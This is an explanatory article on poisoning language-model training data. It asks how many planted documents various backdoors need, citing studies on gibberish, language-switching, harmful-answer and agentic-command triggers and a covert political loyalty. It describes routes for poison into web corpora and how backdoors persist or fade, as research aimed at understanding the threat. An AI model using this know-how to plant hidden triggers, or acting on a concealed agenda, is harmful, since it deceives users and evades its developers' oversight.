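# Do complex behaviors need more poisoned training documents than simple triggered ones?

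## What is a poisoned document, and what makes the behavior it teaches complex?

A poisoned document is a training text that someone has planted or altered to teach a model a behavior its developer does not want. Attacking a machine-learning system through its training data in this way is called data poisoning. An attacker may only need to write some text and put it where a developer is likely to collect it. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are attractive targets because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read, most of it from the open web.

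In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 such documents could teach models of quite different sizes to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Producing gibberish is among the simplest behaviors a model can be taught, and the researchers left open whether "data requirements scale with the complexity of the behaviour to be learned". That question is hard to settle because experiments report the amount of poisoned data in different units, and "complex" can mean at least six things.

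### How a model is trained, and where the poison gets in

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. (A token is a word or a piece of one; 300 tokens make roughly 225 words of English.) In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in a huge corpus. After each batch of text, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens a little more probable. This procedure doesn't check who wrote a text or why. A common rule of thumb, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, is twenty tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 13 billion parameters a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

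A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else. Post-training makes an assistant of it, with much less data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a small but fairly complete example. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text and then took them through three further stages:

- supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, this time on about 144,000 examples of requests with good responses;
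- preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer of each pair more probable and the worse one less;
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and a program rewards the ones that work.

What came out was an agent, a model whose output a computer executes as commands.

Outsiders can add text to the web more easily than to post-training data, which companies mostly curate in private. But Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning examples, and an attacker might get in among them. Researchers also poison fine-tuning data because fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining. In the pipeline of Hu and colleagues, pretraining the largest model took 4.5 days on sixteen GPUs, while supervised fine-tuning took under eight hours on eight. So some of the evidence on richer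 behaviors comes from fine-tuning, where the model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on any poisoned examples.

Web text reaches pretraining corpora largely through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open corpus, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Anyone who can comment on a blog post can therefore add text to the pages from which these corpora are built. But the text must also survive crawling, extraction and filtering. Using simulated comments, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take attempts on nearly 200,000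 pages. The doses in the training experiments count only documents already in the corpus.

### Backdoors

Some poisoned documents are meant to change a model's behavior in every context. For instance, Graf and colleagues planted short exchanges that favored one of two rival companies, with no condition attached, then checked which company the trained model preferred.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a kind of file path. The target behavior is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. In the gibberish experiments, the trigger is a short string and the target behavior is producing a run of random tokens.

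An attacker needs a backdoor behavior to appear when the trigger is present and stay absent otherwise, which is why ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors. The success rate on triggered prompts is therefore only half of a result. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German, they also measured how often it stayed in English with no trigger and with a phrase that resembled the trigger. Clean training data helps keep the behavior from appearing without the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls in fine-tuned agents, credits the benign examples with keeping the backdoor conditional, and found that the backdoor was no longer hidden when there was more poisoned than benign data.

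### Three measures of dose

Experimenters can report the amount of poisoned training data in three ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training data, measured in documents or tokens. The third measure is the total number of poisoned tokens.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model. Their smallest model had 600 million parameters and a standard corpus of 12 billion tokens. The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of that corpus, a share more than twenty times larger.

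| Experiment | Poison count | Poisoned tokens | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoning rate (by tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Souly and colleagues, 600M model | 250 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B model, a low dose | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 100 billion | 0.0005% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B model, main dose | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 100 billion | 0.1% |

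(The token figures for Hu and colleagues follow from their rates, and the count in the last row assumes that documents at the main dose were as long as those at the lower ones.)

Comparing the first and third rows, Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents as the other team but only about a fifth more poisoned text, because their documents were short, at about 200 tokens each. The relative size of the two doses therefore depends on whether we count documents or tokens. Neither team tested which measure matters by varying the length of documents while keeping their number fixed.

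Rates can also mislead because fine-tuning sets are small, so even a modest number of poisoned examples makes up a large share of the data. *SilentCall* reports that no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and that some runs failed even when 49% of the data was poisoned. The gibberish attack worked at a rate of 0.00016%. Compared by rate alone, the agent backdoor would seem hundreds of thousands of times harder to plant. The gap in the number of poisoned examples is only about threefold, and even that figure compares two different stages of training.

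It also matters whether a poisoning rate refers to documents or tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words. A long page with one such comment counts as a whole poisoned document, even though almost all of its tokens are clean.

### Six things "complex" can mean

Five target behaviors serve as test cases. Three come from Souly and colleagues: producing gibberish, switching to German, and answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The fourth, from Hu and colleagues, is an agent issuing a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The fifth is pursuing an agenda. The closest example is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit one particular politician.

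Poisoned behaviors differ in how much the output depends on the input. The agent's command is a fixed string, so the output is the same whatever the user asks. Gibberish varies from one occasion to the next, but it doesn't depend on the prompt either. A German continuation has to follow from the English text before it, and an answer to a harmful request has to address that request. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only fixed strings. They say they did not test commands that adapt to the state of the machine, or a coding agent that writes a flaw tailored to each codebase.

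**Collapse or directed shift.** For any prompt, a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Souly and colleagues, in an appendix, sort backdoors by what the trigger does to that spread. In a collapse the normal range of continuations disappears and something degenerate takes its place, such as noise or a stock phrase. In a directed shift the output stays coherent and moves somewhere in particular. They count German as a shift of this kind, and they treat belief manipulation and the insertion of code vulnerabilities as more than collapse too. This sounds like input dependence under another name, but it isn't. Among the collapses they list an attack that makes the model repeat its context back, and there the output depends on the input completely. (Where the agent's command belongs they do not say. It looks most like the stock phrase.)

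A behavior can be complex because it takes many steps, but most of the examples here take fewer than their names suggest. Hu and colleagues score single responses of at most 256 tokens by whether the command appears. The attacker's script carries out any elaborate steps that follow, outside the model, so this backdoor can do enormous damage although the model does very little. Even the agenda example is a weak test of persistence, because Lamerton and Roger use conversations of several turns but count a conversation as a success if any one turn shows the behavior. Pursuing an aim over many conversations, holding back in one to gain in another, would be more complex in this sense.

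**Range of situations.** A behavior is presumably harder to learn when it has to take a different form in each situation. A model that outputs gibberish can do so after any text, with nothing to work out in each new case. Lamerton and Roger draw roughly this distinction as a spectrum, from a backdoor with a fixed trigger to a general secret loyalty, and place their own models in between. The agent's command doesn't fit the distinction neatly, because the response never changes but has to appear in many different tasks. For that reason, Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned documents over 20 technical domains with 500 topics in each.

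Complexity also depends on whether the model could already produce the behavior without the poison. A pretrained model that has had no safety training will continue a harmful text as it would any other, which Souly and colleagues call "in-distribution" behavior. Researchers therefore can't detect a harmful-answer backdoor until later training has taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues used German in their pretraining experiments partly because an unprompted change of language is abnormal at every stage. The harmful-answer backdoor restores behavior that safety training had suppressed, which may affect how many examples it needs. In contrast, the agent of Hu and colleagues could not yet do command-line work when it saw the poisoned documents, because it learned its format for tool use only later, in post-training.

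**The trigger can be intricate** even when the response is simple, and an attacker can in principle combine any trigger with any behavior. Souly and colleagues list triggers from earlier work that are more complex than a fixed phrase, including sentence structure, writing style and mentions of events after the model's release. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) measures intricacy by the number of strings, from one to ten, that must all appear in the input for the backdoor to fire. In the politician experiment, the model has to judge what the user believes and who would gain from it, rather than just match a string.

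| Target behavior | Depends on the input? | Collapse or shift | Steps | Situations | Could the model already do it? | Trigger in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | No | Collapse | One response | Any text, nothing to adapt | Needs no skill, but abnormal at every stage | Fixed string |
| Switching to German | Yes | Shift | One response | Any text, adapted each time | Abnormal unprompted; needs some German | Fixed phrase |
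| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Shift | One response | Many kinds of request | Yes, before safety training | Fixed phrase |
| Issuing a command as an agent | No | Nearer to collapse | One command | Many tasks, same response | Tool format comes only in post-training | Rare string, or any file path with a certain company's name |
| Pursuing an agenda | Yes | Shift | Several turns, one is enough to count | Many, within a narrow condition | Can argue a case; the loyalty is new | A judgment about the user |

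The agenda ranks at or near the top of most columns, and few people would dispute that. The order of the other four depends on what complexity means. German is more complex than the agent's command if complexity means fitting the output to the input, but less complex if it means acting in a format the model hasn't learned yet. Answering harmful requests involves a wider range of behavior than producing gibberish, but a raw pretrained model answers them without being taught to, and it never produces that sort of gibberish.

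The literature tends to treat behaviors as if they could be ranked by complexity. Souly and colleagues give agentic backdoors as their example of a more complex attack, and Hu and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as having "simpler payloads". That ranking is fair if it refers to seriousness, since an agent's action is a more serious matter than a line of German. But the German backdoor's output is arguably more complex, because it has to produce a new text for every prompt, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor reproduces one string.

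The most direct comparison available has a similar problem. Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, using the same fine-tuning setup as for their politician models, and found that it needed far fewer examples. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the behavior. That may well be right, but the two conditions differ in the trigger as much as in the response.

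## How many documents does a simple triggered behavior need?

Researchers have probably measured the number of poisoned documents needed more carefully for gibberish than for any other planted behavior. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch to find that number. At every model size they tried, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not.

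This was surprising because researchers had mostly thought of pretraining poison as a percentage of the training data. One 2024 study gave its attacker 0.1% of the data, whatever the size of the model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the corpus, poisoning would become less practical as models and their training sets grew.

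### The gibberish experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through training, and ran each of these 24 set-ups with three random seeds.

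In the main series, larger models come with larger corpora. The extra clean text might dilute the poison while the extra parameters help the model learn from fewer examples, and the two effects could cancel. The half and double corpora isolate the effect of dilution by changing only the corpus and keeping the model the same.

Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and broke into random tokens after the trigger. To find out whether a model had learned to do the same, the researchers took 300 excerpts from outside the training data and had the model continue each one with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, it is

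perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If a model assigned every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, as if each token had been drawn from 50 equally likely ones. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, because in prose the earlier words narrow down what can come next.

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, the level at which they judged the text to be noticeably degraded. This measure is an average over 300 prompts, so it doesn't give an attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts that ended in gibberish. The exact threshold matters little here because, in the runs with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size.

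The backdoor appeared suddenly during training. Anthropic's own account of the study plots perplexity against the number of poisoned documents the model has seen so far. The perplexity of the text after the trigger stays fairly low for a long stretch and then jumps. In the 600-million-parameter models, the jump comes after roughly 150 to 250 documents, and this range is about the same whether the corpus is half, equal to or double the standard size. The jump comes after 100 to 200 documents in the 2-billion-parameter models and after about 100 to 125 in the two largest sizes.

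That shape is the most likely reason why 100 documents failed. Those runs ended before the jump, or just as it was about to begin, so their curves never rise. On this measure, 100 documents had no visible effect, rather than a proportionally smaller effect than 250. The runs with 500 documents are consistent with this explanation, since their perplexity began to climb after 20 to 25% of training, when the models had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Doubling the total from 250 to 500 made the backdoor appear earlier in training, but after the models had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

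The researchers tested no doses between 100 and 250 documents, so the smallest dose that works could be anywhere in that range. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the curves suggest that it is close to 100. The smallest model may need close to 250, because its perplexity started to rise only about three quarters of the way through training and finished about 240 points higher, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models.

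### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues also used a switch from English to German to test whether the number of poisoned documents would still matter more than their share of the training data when the model's output stays coherent.

Training more models from scratch would have been expensive, so the team used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, with poisoned sequences mixed into the data. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In a poisoned sequence, the text switched from English to German after the trigger.

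They varied the share of poisoned sequences within each poisoned batch and how often those batches occurred, with overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. (The paper gives the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another.) Here they could score each output as German or not, which gives a proper attack success rate. Success rates were similar across runs trained on the same number of poisoned sequences, even though the runs with lower poisoning rates had also trained on far more clean text by that point.

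A second test varied how much clean data Pythia was trained on before the poison. The researchers took snapshots of the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned sequences. They used the same low learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, for all three. The attack reached a high success rate on every snapshot after four batches, so the snapshot trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest was no harder to poison.

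Four batches of 1,024 sequences are about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents needed to teach a model to produce gibberish. Most of the difference could come from how densely the researchers packed the poisoned examples, rather than from the behavior being more complex.

### Why crowded batches waste poison

Each training step averages the gradients from all the sequences in a batch, then updates the parameters once. A hundred poisoned sequences in one batch therefore contribute to a single update, and their gradients are largely redundant. Spread over a hundred batches, the same sequences contribute to a hundred updates, each computed after the earlier ones have changed the model.

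Souly and colleagues suggest that denser batches needed more poisoned examples because a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps (successive updates to its parameters) on poisoned data before it learns the behavior. A Pythia batch contains about 100 poisoned sequences at a density of 10% and about 500 at 50%, so ten poisoned steps use about 1,000 examples at the lower density and 5,000 at the higher. The measurements fit this fairly well. Models trained on denser batches learned the behavior in slightly fewer steps, but still needed more examples overall. The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect on the number of poisoned steps needed. The team presents this explanation as a guess that needs more work, and expects the effect of density not to matter in a real attack, where a batch would seldom contain more than one poisoned document.

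In the gibberish runs, 260 billion tokens make about 124,000 batches at Pythia's batch size, so 250 poisoned documents scattered among them would nearly all land in separate batches, giving about 250 poisoned steps. The German backdoor took about 4,100 examples in four steps, which is about sixteen times as many examples as gibberish but only a sixtieth as many steps. Both ratios depend heavily on how the poisoned examples are packed into batches, so we can't use either to judge which behavior is harder to learn. Souly and colleagues don't give a minimum dose for German in pretraining to compare with the 250.

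### How clean training wears the backdoor down

Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly. In another run, they trained the late Pythia snapshot on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean data for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the original schedule. The success rate declined roughly logarithmically, so each equal drop took longer than the one before.

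How fast a backdoor faded also depended on how the poisoned data was mixed into training. The team compared three mixtures that had all reached near-perfect success. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The team could not identify a clear pattern and, with only three cases, did not propose a general rule.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the fully poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This mistake disappeared quickly during clean training, well before the backdoor did. A backdoor planted early could therefore end up weaker but harder to notice.

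Training aimed directly at the behavior was much more effective. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and 250 steps of this brought the success rate almost to zero. This is a severe test because the developer happens to train against exactly the behavior that the attacker planted. The team did not test whether the backdoor in the gibberish models would survive realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 documents applies to raw pretrained models.

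The timing of the poisoned documents probably matters too. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data and checked how well models remembered them. The finished model did not remember insertions made only in the first quarter of training, and it remembered those made only in the last quarter better than those spread throughout. In the gibberish experiment, the poisoned documents were spread over the whole of training, so every model kept seeing them until near the end. The same 250 documents might have less effect if they all came early.

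### What "near-constant" means

Souly and colleagues found, as their paper's title says, that the smallest number of poisoned documents needed to teach a model a given behavior hardly changes as the model gains parameters and trains on more tokens. They make no claim about how this number differs between behaviors. It could be 200 for gibberish and 20,000 for a more complex behavior, and both numbers could still stay constant as models grow.

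If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the corpus, the number of poisoned documents required would grow in proportion to the corpus, so 250 documents at 6 billion tokens would become more than 10,000 at 260 billion. The experiment rules out anything close to that. It doesn't rule out a smaller increase, because it tested doses of 100, 250 and 500, and the minimum could more than double from one model size to another without changing which of those doses succeed. The position of the jump is more precise evidence, and it shows the larger models needing somewhat fewer documents than the smallest.

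Anthropic acknowledges that it is unknown whether the pattern continues at much larger scales. Wei and colleagues note that developers trained Llama 3, a commercial model family from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly sixty times the largest corpus in the gibberish experiment.

Later work has tended to adopt the figure of 250 without testing it. Graf and colleagues use it as their threshold when calculating how many web pages an attacker would have to reach. But their runs with the two rival companies also provide a partial check on the figure, though they were not designed to. They fixed the poisoning rate and trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model at the same rate saw more poison. Multiplying the rate by the corpus size gives the absolute amount of poison, which is nearly the same in some runs whose rates differ tenfold.

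| Model size | Poisoning rate (by tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Shift toward the favored company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | about 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The shifts, which Graf and colleagues measured before any post-training, follow the amount of poison much more closely than the rate. The two runs at 0.01% differ by 8 points, while the pairs with similar amounts differ by 1 or 2. Similar amounts don't always produce such similar shifts. A 150-million-parameter model that saw about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16 points, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model that saw 520,000 shifted by only 11.2. Still, the absolute amount again looks like the better guide, this time for a different behavior that has no trigger and was trained by a different team.

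Diluting rare text in a larger corpus can weaken a model's memorization of it. Wei and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts repeated up to 256 times. For the same number of repetitions, the model trained on the larger corpus remembered less on nearly every test. Dilution made little difference to the gibberish backdoor, however, when Souly and colleagues varied the corpus fourfold at a fixed model size.

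A possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean training has few chances to correct what the model does after it. A biography shares names, places and phrasing with much other text, and each new page may disturb what the model learned. If that's right, the number of documents needed would be most likely to stay constant for backdoors with strange triggers, and less likely to do so for planted beliefs or behaviors meant to appear in ordinary conversation. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that diluting the poison with clean data sometimes strengthened its effect.

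Rate does matter when the outcome is general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matched clean ones and measured how much worse the poisoned models predicted ordinary text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, follows an approximate power law in the poisoning rate ε:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a is not a whole number, and both a and C change with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues prove that if training responded smoothly to a small amount of poison, a would generally be 2, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. They attribute the fractional exponent to rare but informative examples in the clean data. Under any law of this form with a positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as the corpus grows.

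This is consistent with the gibberish result. Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do, and they measured perplexity on ordinary text without a trigger, which a well-made backdoor should not affect. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to add more poison as the corpus grows, but this is apparently unnecessary for producing a single response to a rare phrase.

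### Why these behaviors, and what the researchers left open

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German because both can be measured during pretraining, not because they are the most worrying things a poisoned model could produce. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests would have been, in their words, the "ideal choice", but it shows only after safety training. The team would have had to finish each run and post-train the model before measuring anything, so they could not have drawn the curves that show where the jump occurs. German also had the advantages that anyone can check it objectively and that a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher.

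The best dose measurements therefore come from behaviors that are easy to recognize in an unfinished model. The same paper's fine-tuning experiments include harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But those experiments start from a model that other people had already pretrained and post-trained, so they give no pretraining dose to compare with 250 documents.

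Anthropic says the finding is about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". It says the pattern might not hold for planting flaws in code or bypassing a model's safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than gibberish. These behaviors may be harder to achieve without taking more documents to learn. As Souly and colleagues summarize the 2024 study that assumed a 0.1% share of poisoned data, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training and the backdoor for harmful requests mostly did not. Post-training works directly against the harmful-request backdoor but has little effect on the gibberish one, so a model could learn the harmful behavior quickly in pretraining and still lose it first in later training.

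## Why would a complex behavior need more examples?

There are theoretical reasons, most of them older than language models, to expect complex behaviors to need more poisoned documents than producing gibberish does. A behavior could need more examples because it takes longer to specify, because it covers more separate situations, or because the model initially gives it a very low probability. If the initial probability is what matters, an elaborate behavior can need fewer examples than a trivial one.

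### Description length

Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, each of which assigns an output to every input, and one of them is correct. The learner sees random examples of the correct rule at work and settles on any candidate that fits them all. This goes badly if a poor candidate happens to fit. Take a candidate that gives the wrong output on more than a share ε of inputs. Its chance of fitting one random example is below 1 − ε, and its chance of fitting m of them is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is never more than e^(−εm). The chance that some poor candidate fits everything is at most that number times the length of the list. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

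m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, H is the list of candidates, and |H| is the number of candidates. The error rate we will tolerate is ε, the risk we accept of choosing a candidate with a higher error rate is δ, and ln is the natural logarithm.

More complex rules take more bits to write down, which makes |H| larger. There are 2¹⁰⁰ different strings of 100 bits, so for rules that take 100 bits, ln|H| is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 720 examples. For rules of 1,000 bits it gives about 6,960, so a rule ten times as long needs nearly ten times as many examples.

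That number is enough even for a learner that picks the worst candidate that fits the examples, but a real learner may need far fewer. Consider the rule "after the trigger, output this string", where the string is 100 random bits. The formula gives 720 examples, but a single example shows the whole string. The derivation allows for examples that each rule out a poor candidate only with probability ε, whereas a poisoned document hundreds of tokens long can rule out nearly all poor candidates at once. An agent's command can therefore be long without requiring many documents.

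The formula also treats all candidate rules as equally likely. If the learner instead gives each rule h an initial probability P(h) and picks the most probable rule that fits, ln(1/P(h)) for the correct rule h replaces ln|H| in the derivation. For a 1,000-bit rule with an initial probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the number of examples falls from 6,960 to about 170.

Pretraining gives a model strong expectations of this kind. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance, and measures it for programs that can use a pretrained model. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could get strong performance out of pretrained models. In snapshots from different points in training, strong performance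 often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training.

So a behavior's length depends on the model. It could be long relative to a half-trained model and short relative to a finished assistant, which is another reason not to assume that a dose measured in fine-tuning applies to pretraining. Even for a behavior of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the formula gives about 55,500 examples. Developers routinely fine-tune models with far fewer, so the formula is a poor way to forecast a dose, though it supports the general idea that arbitrary detail requires more data.

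### Coverage

Some behaviors consist of many unrelated cases, such as a different arbitrary response for each subject. Learning some of the responses doesn't help a model predict the others, so every case has to appear in the training data.

If each poisoned document shows one case at random, the first few documents nearly always show something new and the later ones mostly repeat. Once j cases have appeared, the next document shows a new one with probability (k − j)/k, so the average wait is k/(k − j) documents. Adding up the waits gives the solution to what mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem:

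expected documents = k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

This comes to about 29 documents for 10 cases and about 519 for 100. The last case takes the most documents, an average of 10 of the 29 when there are 10 cases and 100 of the 519 when there are 100.

An attacker who can choose exactly what goes into the corpus can avoid the extra documents by writing one per case. But one who posts comments on web pages can't choose which of them survive crawling and filtering, so they would need a number closer to the random figure.

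The number of documents needed also depends on how an experimenter defines success. After m random documents, the expected share of cases the model has seen is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵐ. With k = 100 cases, about 230 documents cover 90% of them, so a study that accepts an attack success rate of 90% would report less than half the number needed for full coverage. These figures assume that one document is enough to teach a case, which is optimistic. If each case were as hard to learn as the gibberish backdoor and took 250 documents, ten cases would take 2,500, even if the documents were split evenly among them.

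All of this depends on the cases being unrelated, which they seldom are in practice. Hu and colleagues wrote poisoned documents on 10,000 technical topics for their agent backdoor. If those topics were unrelated cases, it would take about 98,000 documents on randomly chosen topics to cover them all. But the command is the same for every topic, so the model has to learn that the topic doesn't matter, and a modest variety of topics may be enough for that. Answers to harmful requests do differ, but a model that could already write them may only need to learn not to refuse when the trigger is present.

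An agenda that requires the model to act differently in each situation seems to need more poisoned examples, unless the model already has a concept that connects the situations, such as a familiar kind of persona.

### What the model already expects

We can treat training as Bayesian updating. Before it sees any poison, the model in effect gives certain odds against the rule "when the trigger appears, do this". Each poisoned example multiplies the odds in the rule's favor by some factor. On a logarithmic scale the factors add up, so the number of examples needed to reach even odds is roughly

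n ≈ log(prior odds against the behavior) / (evidence per example)

With logarithms to base 2, both quantities are in bits.

For example, a model could need fewer poisoned examples to learn to switch to German than to learn to output a particular string of ten random letters. Suppose it already represents a switch to German as one of about a thousand ways a text might continue. The odds against German are then about 1,000 to 1, or 10 bits. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, so the odds against any particular one are about 47 bits. If every poisoned example supplies 2 bits of evidence, the model needs 5 examples to learn the switch and about 24 to learn the string.

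German is by far the more complex output, since it requires grammar, vocabulary and some sense of the preceding text. But the model learned all of that from clean text, so the poisoned documents only have to connect it to the trigger.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that each example provides 2 bits of evidence for both behaviors. An ideal reasoner would learn the string almost immediately, because the same ten random letters would be very unlikely to follow the same trigger twice by chance. Language models evidently learn much less from each document, since 100 documents failed to teach them gibberish. If the evidence per example differs enough between two behaviors, the order of how many examples they need can switch back.

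The same difficulty arises in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024). In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. The paper models this as Bayesian updating over possible tasks, with one update after each example. Because some examples are more informative than others, it multiplies the number of examples by a coefficient fitted to the data. Such a coefficient can describe results after the fact, but it doesn't predict how many poisoned documents an untested behavior would need. A toy model in *Homeopathic Learning* illustrates that, in poisoning, the evidence also depends on the clean data, which can show the model which feature of the poisoned examples is the trigger.

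### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Under the Bayesian account, it matters whether the model already has the ability the attacker wants. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits an ability, by surfacing structure the model already contains, from fine-tuning that teaches one, by adding structure it lacked. Elicitation may take very little data. The usual measurements don't separate the two. Accuracy can improve with more data in both cases, and it can start from the same score, because a model that never displays an ability scores the same as one that lacks it.

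Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, which is a kind of backdoor. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on good demonstrations without the password. This brought performance close to the level the password unlocked on every task except writing critiques of code. In some of the paper's results, 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Even training on a weaker model's answers lifted the locked model above that weaker model, though not to the locked model's own full performance.

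Those 4 examples aren't directly comparable to the 250 documents for gibberish. Many passes over the demonstrations worked best in that experiment, so a few examples could produce many updates, while each poisoned document in the gibberish runs contributed to about one. If the number of updates matters as much as Souly and colleagues suspect, the amount of training differed less than the number of examples suggests.

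A few poisoned examples can also seem to teach a complex behavior when the model has learned a much simpler one. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) calls a pretrained ability "strongly relevant" to a task if fine-tuning can adapt it to give correct outputs across the whole task, and "weakly relevant" if this works on only part of the task. If the task is to judge whether a review is favorable, recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant and spotting negative words is weakly relevant. A poisoned model could rely on a weakly relevant ability, score well on test prompts that resemble the poison, and fail on others.

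### What researchers have proved about backdoors

Formal work on backdoors mostly concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes a typical attacker who adds a small mark to spam emails, labels them "not spam" and slips them into a spam filter's training set. Training selects, from a fixed class of rules, a rule with the lowest error on the training data.

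Manoj and Blum show that what decides whether a backdoor is possible is spare room in the class of rules. They define its memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs, none of which occur in clean data, that the rules can label in every possible way while still labeling clean data correctly. If this capacity is zero for the marks available to the attacker, no backdoor can succeed. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and a sufficient number of poisoned examples is on the order of

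(1/ε)(VC(H) + ln(1/δ))

where ε is now the share of marked emails on which the attack may fail. VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It plays the role that ln|H| played earlier, and it works for infinite classes too.

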